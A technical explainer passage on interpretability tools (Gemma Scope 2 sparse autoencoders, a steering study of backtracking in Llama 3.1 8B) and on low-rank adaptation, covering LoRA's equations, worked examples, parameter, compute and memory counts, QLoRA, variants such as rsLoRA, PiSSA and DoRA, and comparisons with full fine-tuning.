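Here σ is a function that sets small values to zero. Each column of *W*_dec is one learned direction, called a latent. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the basic loss for training an SAE as

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the number of non-zero strengths multiplied by λ, the penalty for each active latent. With λ at 0.01, a reconstruction with an error of 0.30 and ten active latents has a loss of 0.40, while one with an error of 0.10 and fifty active latents has a loss of 0.60. Training would push the SAE towards the first, even though it is less accurate. Earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the strengths instead of the count. For the SAEs they released, McDougall and colleagues changed the second term to penalise the squared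 difference between the count and a target, such as 10 or 100 active latents. They also added a penalty for latents that are active very often. These SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, set strengths below it to zero and leave the rest unchanged, which better separates the choice of active latents from the estimate of their strength.

The latents are unlabeled, so researchers or another language model look at the passages that activate each latent most strongly and propose a label. The label may not fit passages that activate it more weakly. A latent can also be active without affecting the output, so researchers still have to remove or amplify it and check whether the output changes.

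An SAE's latents depend on how it was trained. A concept that takes one latent in a small SAE may split into several in a larger one, which can also contain features that the smaller one misses entirely. Barez and colleagues also list duplicate latents and latents that change with the random seed as known failures. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of SAE quality.

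### Gemma Scope 2

Training SAEs for a whole model takes a lot of compute. For a residual stream 4,096 wide, one SAE with 262,144 latents has about 2.1 billion parameters, and it covers only one location in one layer. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 provides trained SAEs for five sizes of its open-weight Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. These have roughly 16,000 or 256,000 latents, and four depths of each model's residual stream also have SAEs with up to a million. The suite also includes transcoders, which approximate an MLP block's calculation rather than its output alone, and models that span several layers.

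Training Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and fitting more than a trillion parameters in total, according to Endigest, an automated summary of Google DeepMind's blog post. Other researchers can load the released SAEs instead of training their own. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page shows how to do this in a few lines of Python, and the licence permits reuse with attribution. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) offers a browser demo of features from the 27-billion-parameter assistant, which is too large to run on an ordinary laptop.

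The SAEs work only with Gemma 3, but someone who fine-tunes Gemma 3 can probably adapt them instead of training new ones from scratch. McDougall and colleagues made the SAEs for the assistant versions by fine-tuning the pretrained models' SAEs on chat data, and they report that this generally preserves reconstruction quality and interpretability.

It is less clear whether SAEs are worth using over simpler tools. McDougall and colleagues list comparisons with simple baselines as an open problem, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has given fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

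### A backtracking direction in a base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, combined several of these tools to study what fine-tuning changes. Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution, write "Wait" and try another approach, which is called backtracking. Ward and colleagues compared the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning it. They looked for the direction as follows:

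1. They generated 300 prompts in ten categories and had the reasoning model write a solution to each.
2. GPT-4o labelled the sentences in which the model backtracked.
3. They ran the base model over the same solutions and recorded its residual stream at layer 10 of 32. They used the tokens about 13 to 8 places before each backtracking sentence, which usually include the start of the previous sentence.
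4. They averaged these activations and subtracted the average over all the labelled data.

They repeated the last two steps with the reasoning model's activations. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Some similarity is expected, though, because both vectors came from the same text and one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other.

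The researchers then added each vector to each model at a range of strengths and counted how often "wait" and "hmm" appeared. The base model's vector greatly increased backtracking in the reasoning model, about as much as the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength. The paper reports these frequencies in graphs, without exact figures.

Ward and colleagues checked several simpler explanations. Adding the average activation, scaling up the existing activations, or using vectors for other reasoning steps had much less effect on backtracking. Random noise increased it slightly. The logit lens showed that the base model's vector did not directly promote "wait" or "but", so it must have acted through later layers.

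The word count is an imperfect measure of backtracking. Without steering, GPT-4o classed 63% of the sentences it flagged as backtracking, compared with 48% at the highest steering strength checked. The researchers read flagged sentences themselves and judged about 83% to be real backtracking. Some of the increase under strong steering may still be extra "waits" without any change of approach. The count would also miss cases where a base model revised its answer without using the counted words.

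When Ward and colleagues used the direction as a probe, they found it throughout the text, and it did not reliably coincide with backtracking. The direction had a strong causal effect but was a poor detector, which is the opposite of the Chameleon result. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

They interpret this to mean that the base model already represented something relevant, and that fine-tuning connected it to a new behaviour. The evidence supports this for one direction in one pair of models, and does not show that base models can't reason this way. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports steering base models along several categories of reasoning.

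What the direction represents is still unclear. Ward, Lin and colleagues say in a summary of the study that they tested whether it represented uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) give that idea some support in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They asked three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models to rate their confidence after each proposed answer, then computed a confidence direction as the difference in mean activations between high and low ratings. In Qwen 3 32B, subtracting this direction raised the probability that the next token would begin a backtrack by 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered the probability by 22 points. A direction derived from backtracking itself had almost the same effect on backtracking but changed the confidence ratings much less. Because all three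 were reasoning models, the result doesn't establish what the direction represents in a base model.

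## How a low-rank adapter works

Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B produces a second set of weight files as large as the first, while a low-rank adapter leaves the original weights frozen and adds only a small file. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *LoRA* on the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task has a low rank.

### The equation and its matrices

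LoRA replaces a weight matrix *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*) *BA*

The table gives the shape of each matrix, with the gate matrix of Llama 3.1 8B at rank 16 as an example.

| Matrix | Shape | Example | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* | *d*_out × *d*_in | 14,336 × 4,096 | No |
| *A* | *r* × *d*_in | 16 × 4,096 | Yes |
| *B* | *d*_out × *r* | 14,336 × 16 | Yes |

The product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, but its rank is at most *r*, which the developer chooses in advance. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried and did not tune it.

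Given an input vector *x*, the adapted layer computes

*h* = *Wx* + (α/*r*) *B*(*Ax*)

In the example, *A* reduces the 4,096 numbers of *x* to 16, and *B* expands those 16 to 14,336. The layer scales the result and adds it to *Wx*. Applying *A* first and then *B* avoids building the full product *BA*, which would have 58.7 million entries.

Before training starts, the software fills *A* with small random numbers and *B* with zeros. *BA* is therefore zero, and the adapted model initially gives exactly the same outputs as the base model.

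### The first training steps

The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Plain gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient, by an amount proportional to a learning rate η. If *G* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix *W*′, the gradients of the two thin matrices are

gradient of *B* = (α/*r*) *G* *A*ᵀ

gradient of *A* = (α/*r*) *B*ᵀ *G*

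Because *B* starts at zero, the gradient of *A* is also zero at the first step, so only *B* changes. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would stay at zero and the adapter would never learn.

After the first step, the change to the weight matrix is

Δ*W* = −η (α/*r*)² *G* *A*ᵀ*A*

Full fine-tuning would have changed the matrix by −η*G*. Multiplying by *A*ᵀ*A* keeps only the part of each row of *G* that lies along the *r* random directions in *A*. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compressing and then decompressing the gradient.

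A two-by-two example shows both effects. Let *W* have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), let the input be (2, 1), and let the correct output be (3, 1). The loss is half the squared distance from the correct output, the rank and α are both 1, and the learning rate is 0.1.

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0.62, 1.06) |
| *B* | (0, 0) | (0.2, −0.4) | (0.32, −0.64) |
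| Output | (2, 3) | (2.4, 2.2) | (2.74, 1.53) |
| Loss | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.17 |

The initial output misses the target by (−1, 2). Multiplying this error by the input gives *G*, with rows (−2, −1) and (4, 2). The gradient of *B* is then (−2, 4), and one step moves *B* to (0.2, −0.4).

The product *BA* now has rows (0.1, 0.2) and (−0.2, −0.4). Full fine-tuning with the same learning rate would have added rows (0.2, 0.1) and (−0.4, −0.2), which lie along the input (2, 1). The adapter's rows instead lie along (0.5, 1), the initial direction of *A*. The adapter's update still reduces the loss because the input has a component in that direction. At the second step, *A* has a nonzero gradient and begins to turn towards the input.

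*A* has little influence until *B* has grown, so an adapter learns slowly at first. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, describes this as an effective learning rate that rises during training. Starting both matrices at random removes the delay, but *BA* is then not zero at the start, so most methods that do this subtract the initial product from *W*. The article also cites a study in which starting only *B* at zero gave better results than starting only *A* at zero, and was less sensitive to the learning rate.

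### Merging and unmerging

After training, a developer can merge the adapter into the model by computing *W* + (α/*r*)*BA* once and storing the result in place of *W*. In the two-by-two case after one step, the merged matrix has rows (1.1, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.6). It has the same shape as *W*, so the merged model runs at the same speed as the base model. Subtracting (α/*r*)*BA* restores *W*, apart from rounding error, and the developer can then add a different adapter's product.

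A merged model is as large as the original, 16.06 GB for Llama 3.1 8B, so merging loses the advantage of a small adapter file. It also makes it harder to serve requests for different adapters in one batch.

The speed of merged models was one of Hu and colleagues' main arguments for LoRA. Earlier adapters were small layers inserted between a model's existing ones. A GPU has to finish one layer before it starts the next, so even a tiny extra layer adds a delay. Hu and colleagues timed GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model, on single inputs of 128 tokens. A forward pass took 19.8 milliseconds without adapter layers, 23.9 (20.7% longer) with one adapter design and 25.8 (30.3% longer) with another. With batches of 32 longer inputs, the delay was only 2% to 3%, although the adapter layers in that test were also smaller.

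### Counting the trained parameters

*A* has *r* × *d*_in entries and *B* has *d*_out × *r*, so an adapter for one matrix has *r*(*d*_in + *d*_out) parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, each unit of rank adds the following number of parameters.

| Matrices in one layer | Calculation | Parameters per unit of rank |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output | 2 × (4,096 + 4,096) | 16,384 |
| Key and value | 2 × (4,096 + 1,024) | 10,240 |
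| Gate, up and down | 3 × (4,096 + 14,336) | 55,296 |
| **One layer** | | **81,920** |
| **32 layers** | | **2,621,440** |

At rank 16 the adapter has 41.9 million parameters, or 0.52% of the model, and takes up 84 MB at 16 bits per parameter. The attention matrices account for 33% of the adapter but only 19% of a layer's own parameters, because an adapter's size depends on the sum of a matrix's dimensions, while the matrix's size depends on their product.

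Thinking Machines published four parameter counts for adapters on this model, all higher than the layers alone would give. The counts match if each adapter also covers the model's final output matrix, which adds 4,096 + 128,256 = 132,352 parameters per unit of rank, or 33.9 million at rank 256.

| Adapted matrices | Rank | Layers alone | With the output matrix | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP | 256 | 0.671 billion | 0.705 billion | 0.70 billion |
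| MLP | 256 | 0.453 billion | 0.487 billion | 0.49 billion |
| Attention | 256 | 0.218 billion | 0.252 billion | 0.25 billion |
| MLP | 128 | 0.226 billion | 0.243 billion | 0.24 billion |

An adapter on the input table would be the same size as one on the output matrix, so we can't tell from the counts alone which one Thinking Machines adapted. The output matrix is more likely, because the model applies it as an ordinary matrix multiplication.

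For a mixture-of-experts model, Thinking Machines gave each expert a separate adapter and divided the rank by the number of active experts. With eight active experts, a nominal rank of 32 gives each expert's adapter a rank of 4.

The savings are larger in bigger models. Hu and colleagues adapted the query and value matrices of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, at rank 4. GPT-3 has 96 layers and is 12,288 wide, so the adapter has 2 × 4 × 24,576 × 96 = 18.9 million parameters. They report that the saved file shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred customised versions would take about 354 GB instead of 35 TB.

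### Computation

For one token and one *N* × *N* matrix, full fine-tuning performs three operations, each of which takes *N*² multiply-adds:

1. The forward pass multiplies *W* by the input.
2. The backward pass multiplies *W*ᵀ by the gradient of the output. This gives the gradient of the input, which the earlier layers need.
3. The backward pass also multiplies the gradient of the output by the input, which gives the gradient of *W*.

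LoRA still needs the first two, because the signal has to travel through the frozen matrix in both directions. It skips the third. The two thin matrices each have *NR* entries, where *R* is the rank, and each needs all three operations, which adds 6*NR*. The totals are

full fine-tuning: 3*N*²

LoRA: 2*N*² + 6*NR*

With *N* = 4,096 and *R* = 16, LoRA takes 33.9 million multiply-adds and full fine-tuning takes 50.3 million, so LoRA needs about 67% as many. At rank 256 it needs 79% as many, and at rank *N*/6, or about 683, the two methods need the same number. This derivation comes from Thinking Machines and leaves out the calculation of attention scores between tokens, which can be significant for long texts.

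At ordinary ranks, LoRA reduces computation during training, because skipping the gradient of *W* saves far more computation than the adapter adds. He and colleagues state the opposite, that LoRA adds computation during training, which is true of the forward pass, where an unmerged adapter adds 2*NR* multiply-adds.

LoRA does fewer multiply-adds than full fine-tuning, but it doesn't always train faster. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured 43.1 tokens per second per GPU with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning, so each token took 25% less time. But *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that LoRA processed about 15% fewer tokens per second than full fine-tuning at a given batch size. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) also found it sometimes slower on an Nvidia A100 with four texts per batch.

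A likely reason is that the adapter's small multiplications take little arithmetic but require the GPU to move a lot of data in and out of memory. *LoRAFusion* (2025) combined some of these operations to move less data, and LoRA training on Llama 3.1 8B became 1.26 times as fast on average.

### Training memory

Training needs memory for the weights, their gradients, the activations and the state of the optimiser, which is the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every trainable weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. If the weight and its gradient take two bytes each and the averages take four bytes each, a trainable weight needs 12 bytes. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that full fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model needs more than 780 GB, which is the same 12 bytes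 per parameter. Some setups also keep a 32-bit copy of each trainable weight.

A frozen weight takes up only the two bytes that store it. The table compares the memory, excluding activations, used by full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B and by training a rank-16 adapter on every attention and MLP matrix.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | none | 16.06 GB |
| Trainable weights | 16.06 GB | 0.08 GB |
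| Gradients | 16.06 GB | 0.08 GB |
| Adam's averages | 64.24 GB | 0.34 GB |
| **Total** | **96.36 GB** | **16.56 GB** |

Hu and colleagues report that low-rank adapters cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The frozen weights alone take 350 GB at 16 bits, so they must have accounted for almost all of the remaining memory.

LoRA saves much less memory on activations, because the backward pass still goes through every layer and needs many of the values that the forward pass computed. This is probably one reason *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* measured a reduction of only about 40% in peak memory at small batch sizes, compared with 83% in the table. Gradient checkpointing reduces activation memory by discarding most of these values and recomputing them when the backward pass needs them.

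Dettmers and colleagues report the memory used to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on one text at a time. The adapter took 26 MB, and the gradients of its inputs took 567 MB, or 18 MB with checkpointing. The frozen model took 5,048 MB even at four bits per weight. Compressing the frozen weights therefore saves far more memory than shrinking the adapter, which would save almost nothing.

### QLoRA

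QLoRA trains ordinary 16-bit adapters on a base model whose frozen weights take about four bits each:

*h* = dequant(*W*₄) *x* + (α/*r*) *BAx*

*W*₄ is the compressed matrix, and "dequant" converts it back to 16-bit numbers. The method works as follows:

1. The software compresses the base weights once, before training.
2. When a layer needs a matrix, the software restores that matrix to 16 bits and multiplies it by the input.
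3. The backward pass uses the restored matrix again to carry gradients to earlier layers. It computes weight gradients only for *A* and *B*.

The four-bit numbers never change, so training doesn't have to make tiny adjustments to coarsely rounded weights.

**NormalFloat.** The Q4_0 format spaces its 16 levels evenly, but trained weights roughly follow a normal distribution, so most are near zero. Dettmers and colleagues therefore designed the NF4 format, which places its levels at quantiles of a normal distribution so that each level should receive about the same number of weights. The levels range from −1 to 1 and include exactly zero. The gaps between them are about 0.08 to 0.09 around zero and about 0.3 at the ends.

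NF4 stores a block of weights by dividing each weight by the largest magnitude in the block and rounding the result to the nearest level. The four weights from the earlier Q4_0 rounding example are rounded as follows.

| Original weight | 0.21 | −0.70 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 0.70 | 0.300 | −1.000 | 0.057 | 0.471 |
| Nearest level | 0.338 | −1.000 | 0.080 | 0.441 |
| Restored weight | 0.237 | −0.700 | 0.056 | 0.309 |

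The largest error is 0.027, compared with 0.04 under Q4_0. NF4 clearly beat other four-bit formats in Dettmers and colleagues' tests on several model families, although giving each level an equal share of the weights does not guarantee the smallest error for every block.

**Double quantisation.** QLoRA uses blocks of 64 weights. A 32-bit scale for each block adds 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight. QLoRA compresses the scales too, to eight bits each, with one 32-bit second-level scale for every 256 of them. The overhead becomes

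8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight

This saves 0.373 bits per weight, or about 3 GB for a model with 65 billion parameters.

**Paged optimisers.** A batch with a very long text can briefly need more memory than the GPU has. QLoRA then moves Adam's averages to the computer's ordinary memory and brings them back for the next weight update. With a 65-billion-parameter model and batches of 16, Dettmers and colleagues found no loss of speed, but they did not measure how much paging slows training when it occurs.

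At 4.127 bits each, 65 billion weights take about 33.5 GB. Dettmers and colleagues report training a model of this size on one 48 GB GPU in 24 hours. For Llama 3.1 8B, the weights in the layers take 3.6 GB. The input table and output matrix usually stay at 16 bits and take another 2.1 GB. A rank-16 adapter with its gradients and Adam's averages takes 0.5 GB. The total is 6.2 GB before activations, compared with 16.6 GB for ordinary LoRA. Dettmers and colleagues also report that QLoRA matched the quality of 16-bit fine-tuning as long as every linear matrix in the layers had an adapter.

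Merging is less convenient with QLoRA because the developer has to restore the base weights to 16 bits before adding *BA*, which gives a full-size model. Compressing the merged model again can erase small corrections. For example, if the compressed format stores only values 0.1 apart, a correction that moves a weight from 0.20 to 0.21 is rounded away. *A Survey of Low-bit Large Language Models* (2024) therefore distinguishes methods like QLoRA, which only reduce the memory needed for training, from those that produce a compressed merged model directly.

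A program running a QLoRA model keeps most of the memory saving if it converts the base weights back to high precision one matrix at a time. Dettmers and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter chat model needs only 5 GB of memory. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that QLoRA brings no benefit when running the model, because the base weights have to return to high precision, but that applies only to a program that converts the whole model at once.

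Because of rounding, a QLoRA adapter also starts from a slightly degraded base model. LoftQ, a later method, sets the initial *BA* to approximate the rounding error. According to *Model Compression and Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024), it computes this approximation from the singular value decomposition of *W* minus its compressed version. In *CLoQ*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead choose the starting adapter to minimise the difference between the original and compressed layers. They report better results than earlier methods, especially with two-bit base weights, where the rounding errors are largest.

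### Variants of LoRA

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to LoRA, often with large reported gains. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined 64 papers on such variants and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. They then tuned it separately for plain LoRA and nine variants. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other. In tests of four of the variants on models of up to 13 billion parameters, the gaps were at most 1.81 points at rank 128. In more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants, He and colleagues also found that well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most of them.

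Reinforcement learning gave more varied results. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small reasoning models on math problems with automatically checked answers. The average score was 40.5 before training, 42.5 with LoRA and 44.9 with full fine-tuning. Their main comparison used one learning rate for every method, so some variants may have scored badly only because that rate did not suit them.

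**Scaling: rsLoRA.** This variant divides by the square root of the rank:

*W*′ = *W* + (α/√*r*) *BA*

The argument for making the scaling factor *s* proportional to 1/√*r* starts from the first-step formula, in which *s* is squared and *A*ᵀ*A* grows in proportion to the rank *r*. The size of the first change is therefore proportional to *s*²*r*, which this choice of *s* keeps constant across ranks. With the original factor, α/*r*, the change shrinks as the rank rises.

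That argument is based on plain gradient descent. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, which removes one factor of *s*, so the first change is proportional to *sr*. The original factor keeps *sr* constant across ranks. Consistent with this, Thinking Machines found almost identical early learning curves at different ranks. Yin and colleagues' results don't support rsLoRA either. It averaged 42.3, while LoRA averaged 42.5.

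**Learning rates: LoRA+.** The equation for *W*′ stays the same, but *B* has a higher learning rate than *A*:

η_*B* = λη_*A*

LoRA+ trains the adapter's two matrices at different learning rates, on the reasoning that in a very wide network no single rate lets both contribute fully to learning. A paper by He and colleagues gives λ, the ratio of the B matrix's learning rate to the A matrix's, as 16. LoRA+ averaged 43.9 in Yin and colleagues' tests, 1.4 points above LoRA, but Thinking Machines could not improve on equal learning rates.

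Thinking Machines also show that LoRA+ and rsLoRA are closely related. With Adam, four settings affect an adapter's training: α, the initial size of *A*'s entries and the two learning rates. They matter only through two combinations:

α × init_*A* × η_*B*  and  init_*A* / η_*A*

The first sets the size of the early updates, and the second sets how many steps *A* needs to change substantially. Raising *B*'s learning rate makes *A* change more slowly by comparison. A larger scaling factor has the same effect if the developer lowers both learning rates to compensate.

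**Starting point: PiSSA.** Instead of random numbers and zeros, PiSSA starts the adapter from the *r* strongest parts of *W*'s singular value decomposition:

*B*₀ = *U*_*r* *S*_*r*^½,  *A*₀ = *S*_*r*^½ *V*_*r*ᵀ

*W*′ = (*W* − *B*₀*A*₀) + *BA*

*U*_*r* and *V*_*r* contain the output and input directions, and *S*_*r* contains the singular values. Subtracting *B*₀*A*₀ makes *W*′ equal *W* at the start. The total change to the model is *BA* − *B*₀*A*₀, which can have rank up to 2*r*.

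PiSSA's developers reported about a 10% improvement on GSM8K, but Lee and colleagues found that PiSSA mainly needs a different learning rate. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, its best rate was a tenth of LoRA's. The loss curved about ten times as sharply around PiSSA's starting point as around LoRA's, which makes large steps more likely to overshoot. On mathematics with Gemma-3-1B, tuned PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks of 32 or less and led by 0.22 to 0.33 points at ranks 128 and 256.

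Yin and colleagues found that PiSSA reduced the average score to 0.2, far below the untrained model's. They argue that reinforcement learning mostly changes a matrix outside its strongest directions, the ones PiSSA trains. A lower learning rate might have prevented the collapse, but these results don't support using PiSSA with reinforcement learning.

**Magnitude and direction: DoRA.** Each row of a weight matrix is a vector with a length and a direction. The row (3, 4), for example, has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). DoRA trains the lengths separately:

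*W*′ = *m* ⊙ (*W* + (α/*r*) *BA*) / ‖*W* + (α/*r*) *BA*‖

Here the division scales every row to length one, and *m* contains a trainable length for each row, which starts at the row's original length. The DoRA paper reports that when LoRA changes a weight's direction more, it tends to change its length more too, whereas full fine-tuning tends slightly to change the length less.

Support for DoRA is mixed. Lee and colleagues found an advantage over LoRA on Gemma-3-1B mainly at low ranks, with a maximum of 1.1 points on mathematics at rank 8. In Yin and colleagues' tests, DoRA averaged 46.6, higher than both LoRA and full fine-tuning. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports one reinforcement learning run on Qwen 3 8B in which rank-16 DoRA scored 84.0% on a set of hard mathematics problems, against 77.3% for full fine-tuning. Over three runs with different random seeds, however, DoRA averaged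 74.4% with a spread of 10.9 points, and full fine-tuning averaged 73.2% with a spread of 7.6. The four-point lead that Yin and colleagues found could easily be noise if their tests had a similar spread.

**What is trained: LoRA-XS.** This variant freezes both thin matrices and trains only a small square matrix *R* between them:

*W*′ = *W* + *BRA*

*A* and *B* come from the singular value decomposition of *W*, and *R* has *r*² entries, or 256 parameters per matrix at rank 16. Llama 3.1 8B has 224 attention and MLP matrices, so the whole adapter has 57,344 parameters instead of 41.9 million. A related method, LoRA-SB, trains the same kind of square matrix but derives *A* and *B* from the gradient at the first step of full fine-tuning.

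Yin and colleagues tested two ways of freezing parts of the adapter. Freezing only *A* gave an average of 43.0, about the same as ordinary LoRA. VeRA, which freezes random versions of both matrices and trains only vectors that rescale them, reached 40.7, almost no improvement on the untrained model. LoRA-XS might do better than VeRA because its frozen matrices are not random, but neither Yin and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested it.

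**Optimiser state: LoFT.** Adam's running averages for *B* combine gradients from many steps, and each of those gradients depended on the value of *A* at the time. As *A* changes, the older gradients no longer refer to the same directions. LoFT leaves the equation for *W*′ alone and converts the old averages to the current directions before adding the new gradient *g*:

*M*_new = β *P*(*M*_old) + (1 − β) *g*

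*P* is the conversion, and β sets how much weight the old average keeps. LoFT treats the average of squared gradients similarly. The aim is to make each update resemble the one Adam would make in full fine-tuning. LoFT's developers reported a 40% improvement over DoRA on commonsense questions. Lee and colleagues found LoFT and eight other variants about equal to LoRA on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, but did not test LoFT on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

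## Low-rank adapters compared with full fine-tuning

An adapter with less than 1% as many parameters as the model can often match full fine-tuning on the training task. It falls behind when the dataset is very large or the developer sets it up badly. The two methods also change the weights differently, which can affect what the model forgets even when the task scores are equal.

### Code and mathematics in 2024

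In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Dan Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. For continued pretraining, they used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. For instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers, they used 73 million tokens about programming or 103 million about mathematics and went through each dataset up to 16 times. They put LoRA adapters on every attention and MLP matrix and searched for the best learning rate for each method.

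The table gives the highest scores. HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems, and its score is the percentage of the model's programs that pass the tests.

| Training | Benchmark | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, code | HumanEval | 26.3 | 22.4 |
| Continued pretraining, mathematics | GSM8K | 29.3 | 20.3 |
| Instruction tuning, code | HumanEval | 49.7 | 49.8 |
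| Instruction tuning, mathematics | GSM8K | 64.2 | 63.4 |

In continued pretraining, the gap between the adapter and full fine-tuning widened as the data grew. On code, the adapter needed 20 billion tokens to roughly match full fine-tuning's score after 4 billion.

Instruction tuning closed most of the gap, but only at ranks higher than most developers use. After four passes through the programming data, rank 16 scored 35.8 and rank 64 scored 41.7. On mathematics, rank 64 scored 62.4, close to full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues suggest this is because mathematics problems written in English are closer to the model's pretraining data than code is. On a general mix of conversations and tasks, even low ranks matched full fine-tuning in chat quality.

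### Finding the conditions for equal performance

In September 2025, Thinking Machines published a broader comparison, with ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, including a mixture-of-experts model. They trained each model for one pass on Tulu3, an instruction-following dataset, or on part of OpenThoughts3, a dataset of reasoning examples. They tried several learning rates for every condition. They measured loss instead of benchmark scores, which are noisier.

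High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had nearly the same loss throughout training. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first, then kept improving, but more slowly. The lowest ranks slowed down earliest.

Thinking Machines interpret the slowdown as the adapter running out of capacity, and offer two figures for estimating when this happens. Memorising a text dataset takes at most about one bit per token, and earlier research found that networks can store about two bits per parameter. An adapter on every attention and MLP matrix of Llama 2 7B has about 2.5 million parameters per unit of rank, so at rank 256 it has 640 million and could store about 1.3 billion bits. Twenty billion tokens could require 20 billion bits, about fifteen times as much. This is consistent with Biderman and colleagues' poor results in continued pretraining.

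The estimate doesn't explain their results on programming questions. Those 73 million tokens need at most about 73 million bits, and a rank-64 adapter could store 320 million bits, yet it scored well below full fine-tuning. Learning general skills should also take less capacity than memorising every example. Something other than capacity, such as the way the adapter trains, probably limited it.

**Adapted matrices.** The original LoRA experiments adapted only attention matrices. On Llama 3.1 8B, Thinking Machines found that adapting only attention worked much worse than adapting only the MLP blocks. Attention-only adapters at rank 256 had a higher loss than MLP-only adapters at rank 128, although both had about 250 million parameters. Adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters did not improve results further. The pattern also held for the mixture-of-experts model and in reinforcement learning.

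One possible explanation is that, early in fine-tuning, how training on one example changes the model's predictions on another depends on the dot product of the two examples' gradients. The layers with the most parameters contribute most to that product, and in a transformer those are the MLP blocks. An adapter that skips them therefore can't closely imitate full fine-tuning.

**Batch size.** The batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each weight update. On 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch grew, and raising the rank didn't help. With batches of 32, the gap was smaller and shrank during training. Thinking Machines think the likely cause is that training the product *BA* follows a less favourable path than training *W* directly. Both methods had their lowest loss with small batches, so LoRA's disadvantage with large batches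 matters mainly to developers who want them to use many processors at once.

**Learning rate.** The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A fit to results from 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8. For runs of fewer than about 100 steps, the best factor was closer to 15, probably because the adapter starts learning slowly. A developer who reuses a learning rate from full fine-tuning could therefore blame LoRA for poor results caused by a rate that is too low.

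The factor of ten has no accepted explanation. One derivation by Thinking Machines predicts a ratio of the model's width divided by 2α, which would be 64 for Llama 3.1 8B with α at 32. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) predicts that the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning change with model width in the same way if *B* starts with random numbers, *A* starts at zero and the scaling factor doesn't depend on the rank. With that setup, a developer might be able to use the same rate for both.

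### Reinforcement learning at rank one

In reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. They trained the base Llama 3.1 8B model on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, and rewarded correct answers. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the training algorithm calculated each solution's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the solution's own reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and 8 of 32 solutions are correct, each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each incorrect one −0.25. Training raises the probability of solutions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

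LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the experiment, and worked over a wider range of learning rates. Thinking Machines then trained Qwen3 8B on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder dataset. With the best learning rate for each setting, the training curves were almost identical for full fine-tuning and for adapters of different ranks. Accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, was also similar. Both kinds of model learned to backtrack and check their work.

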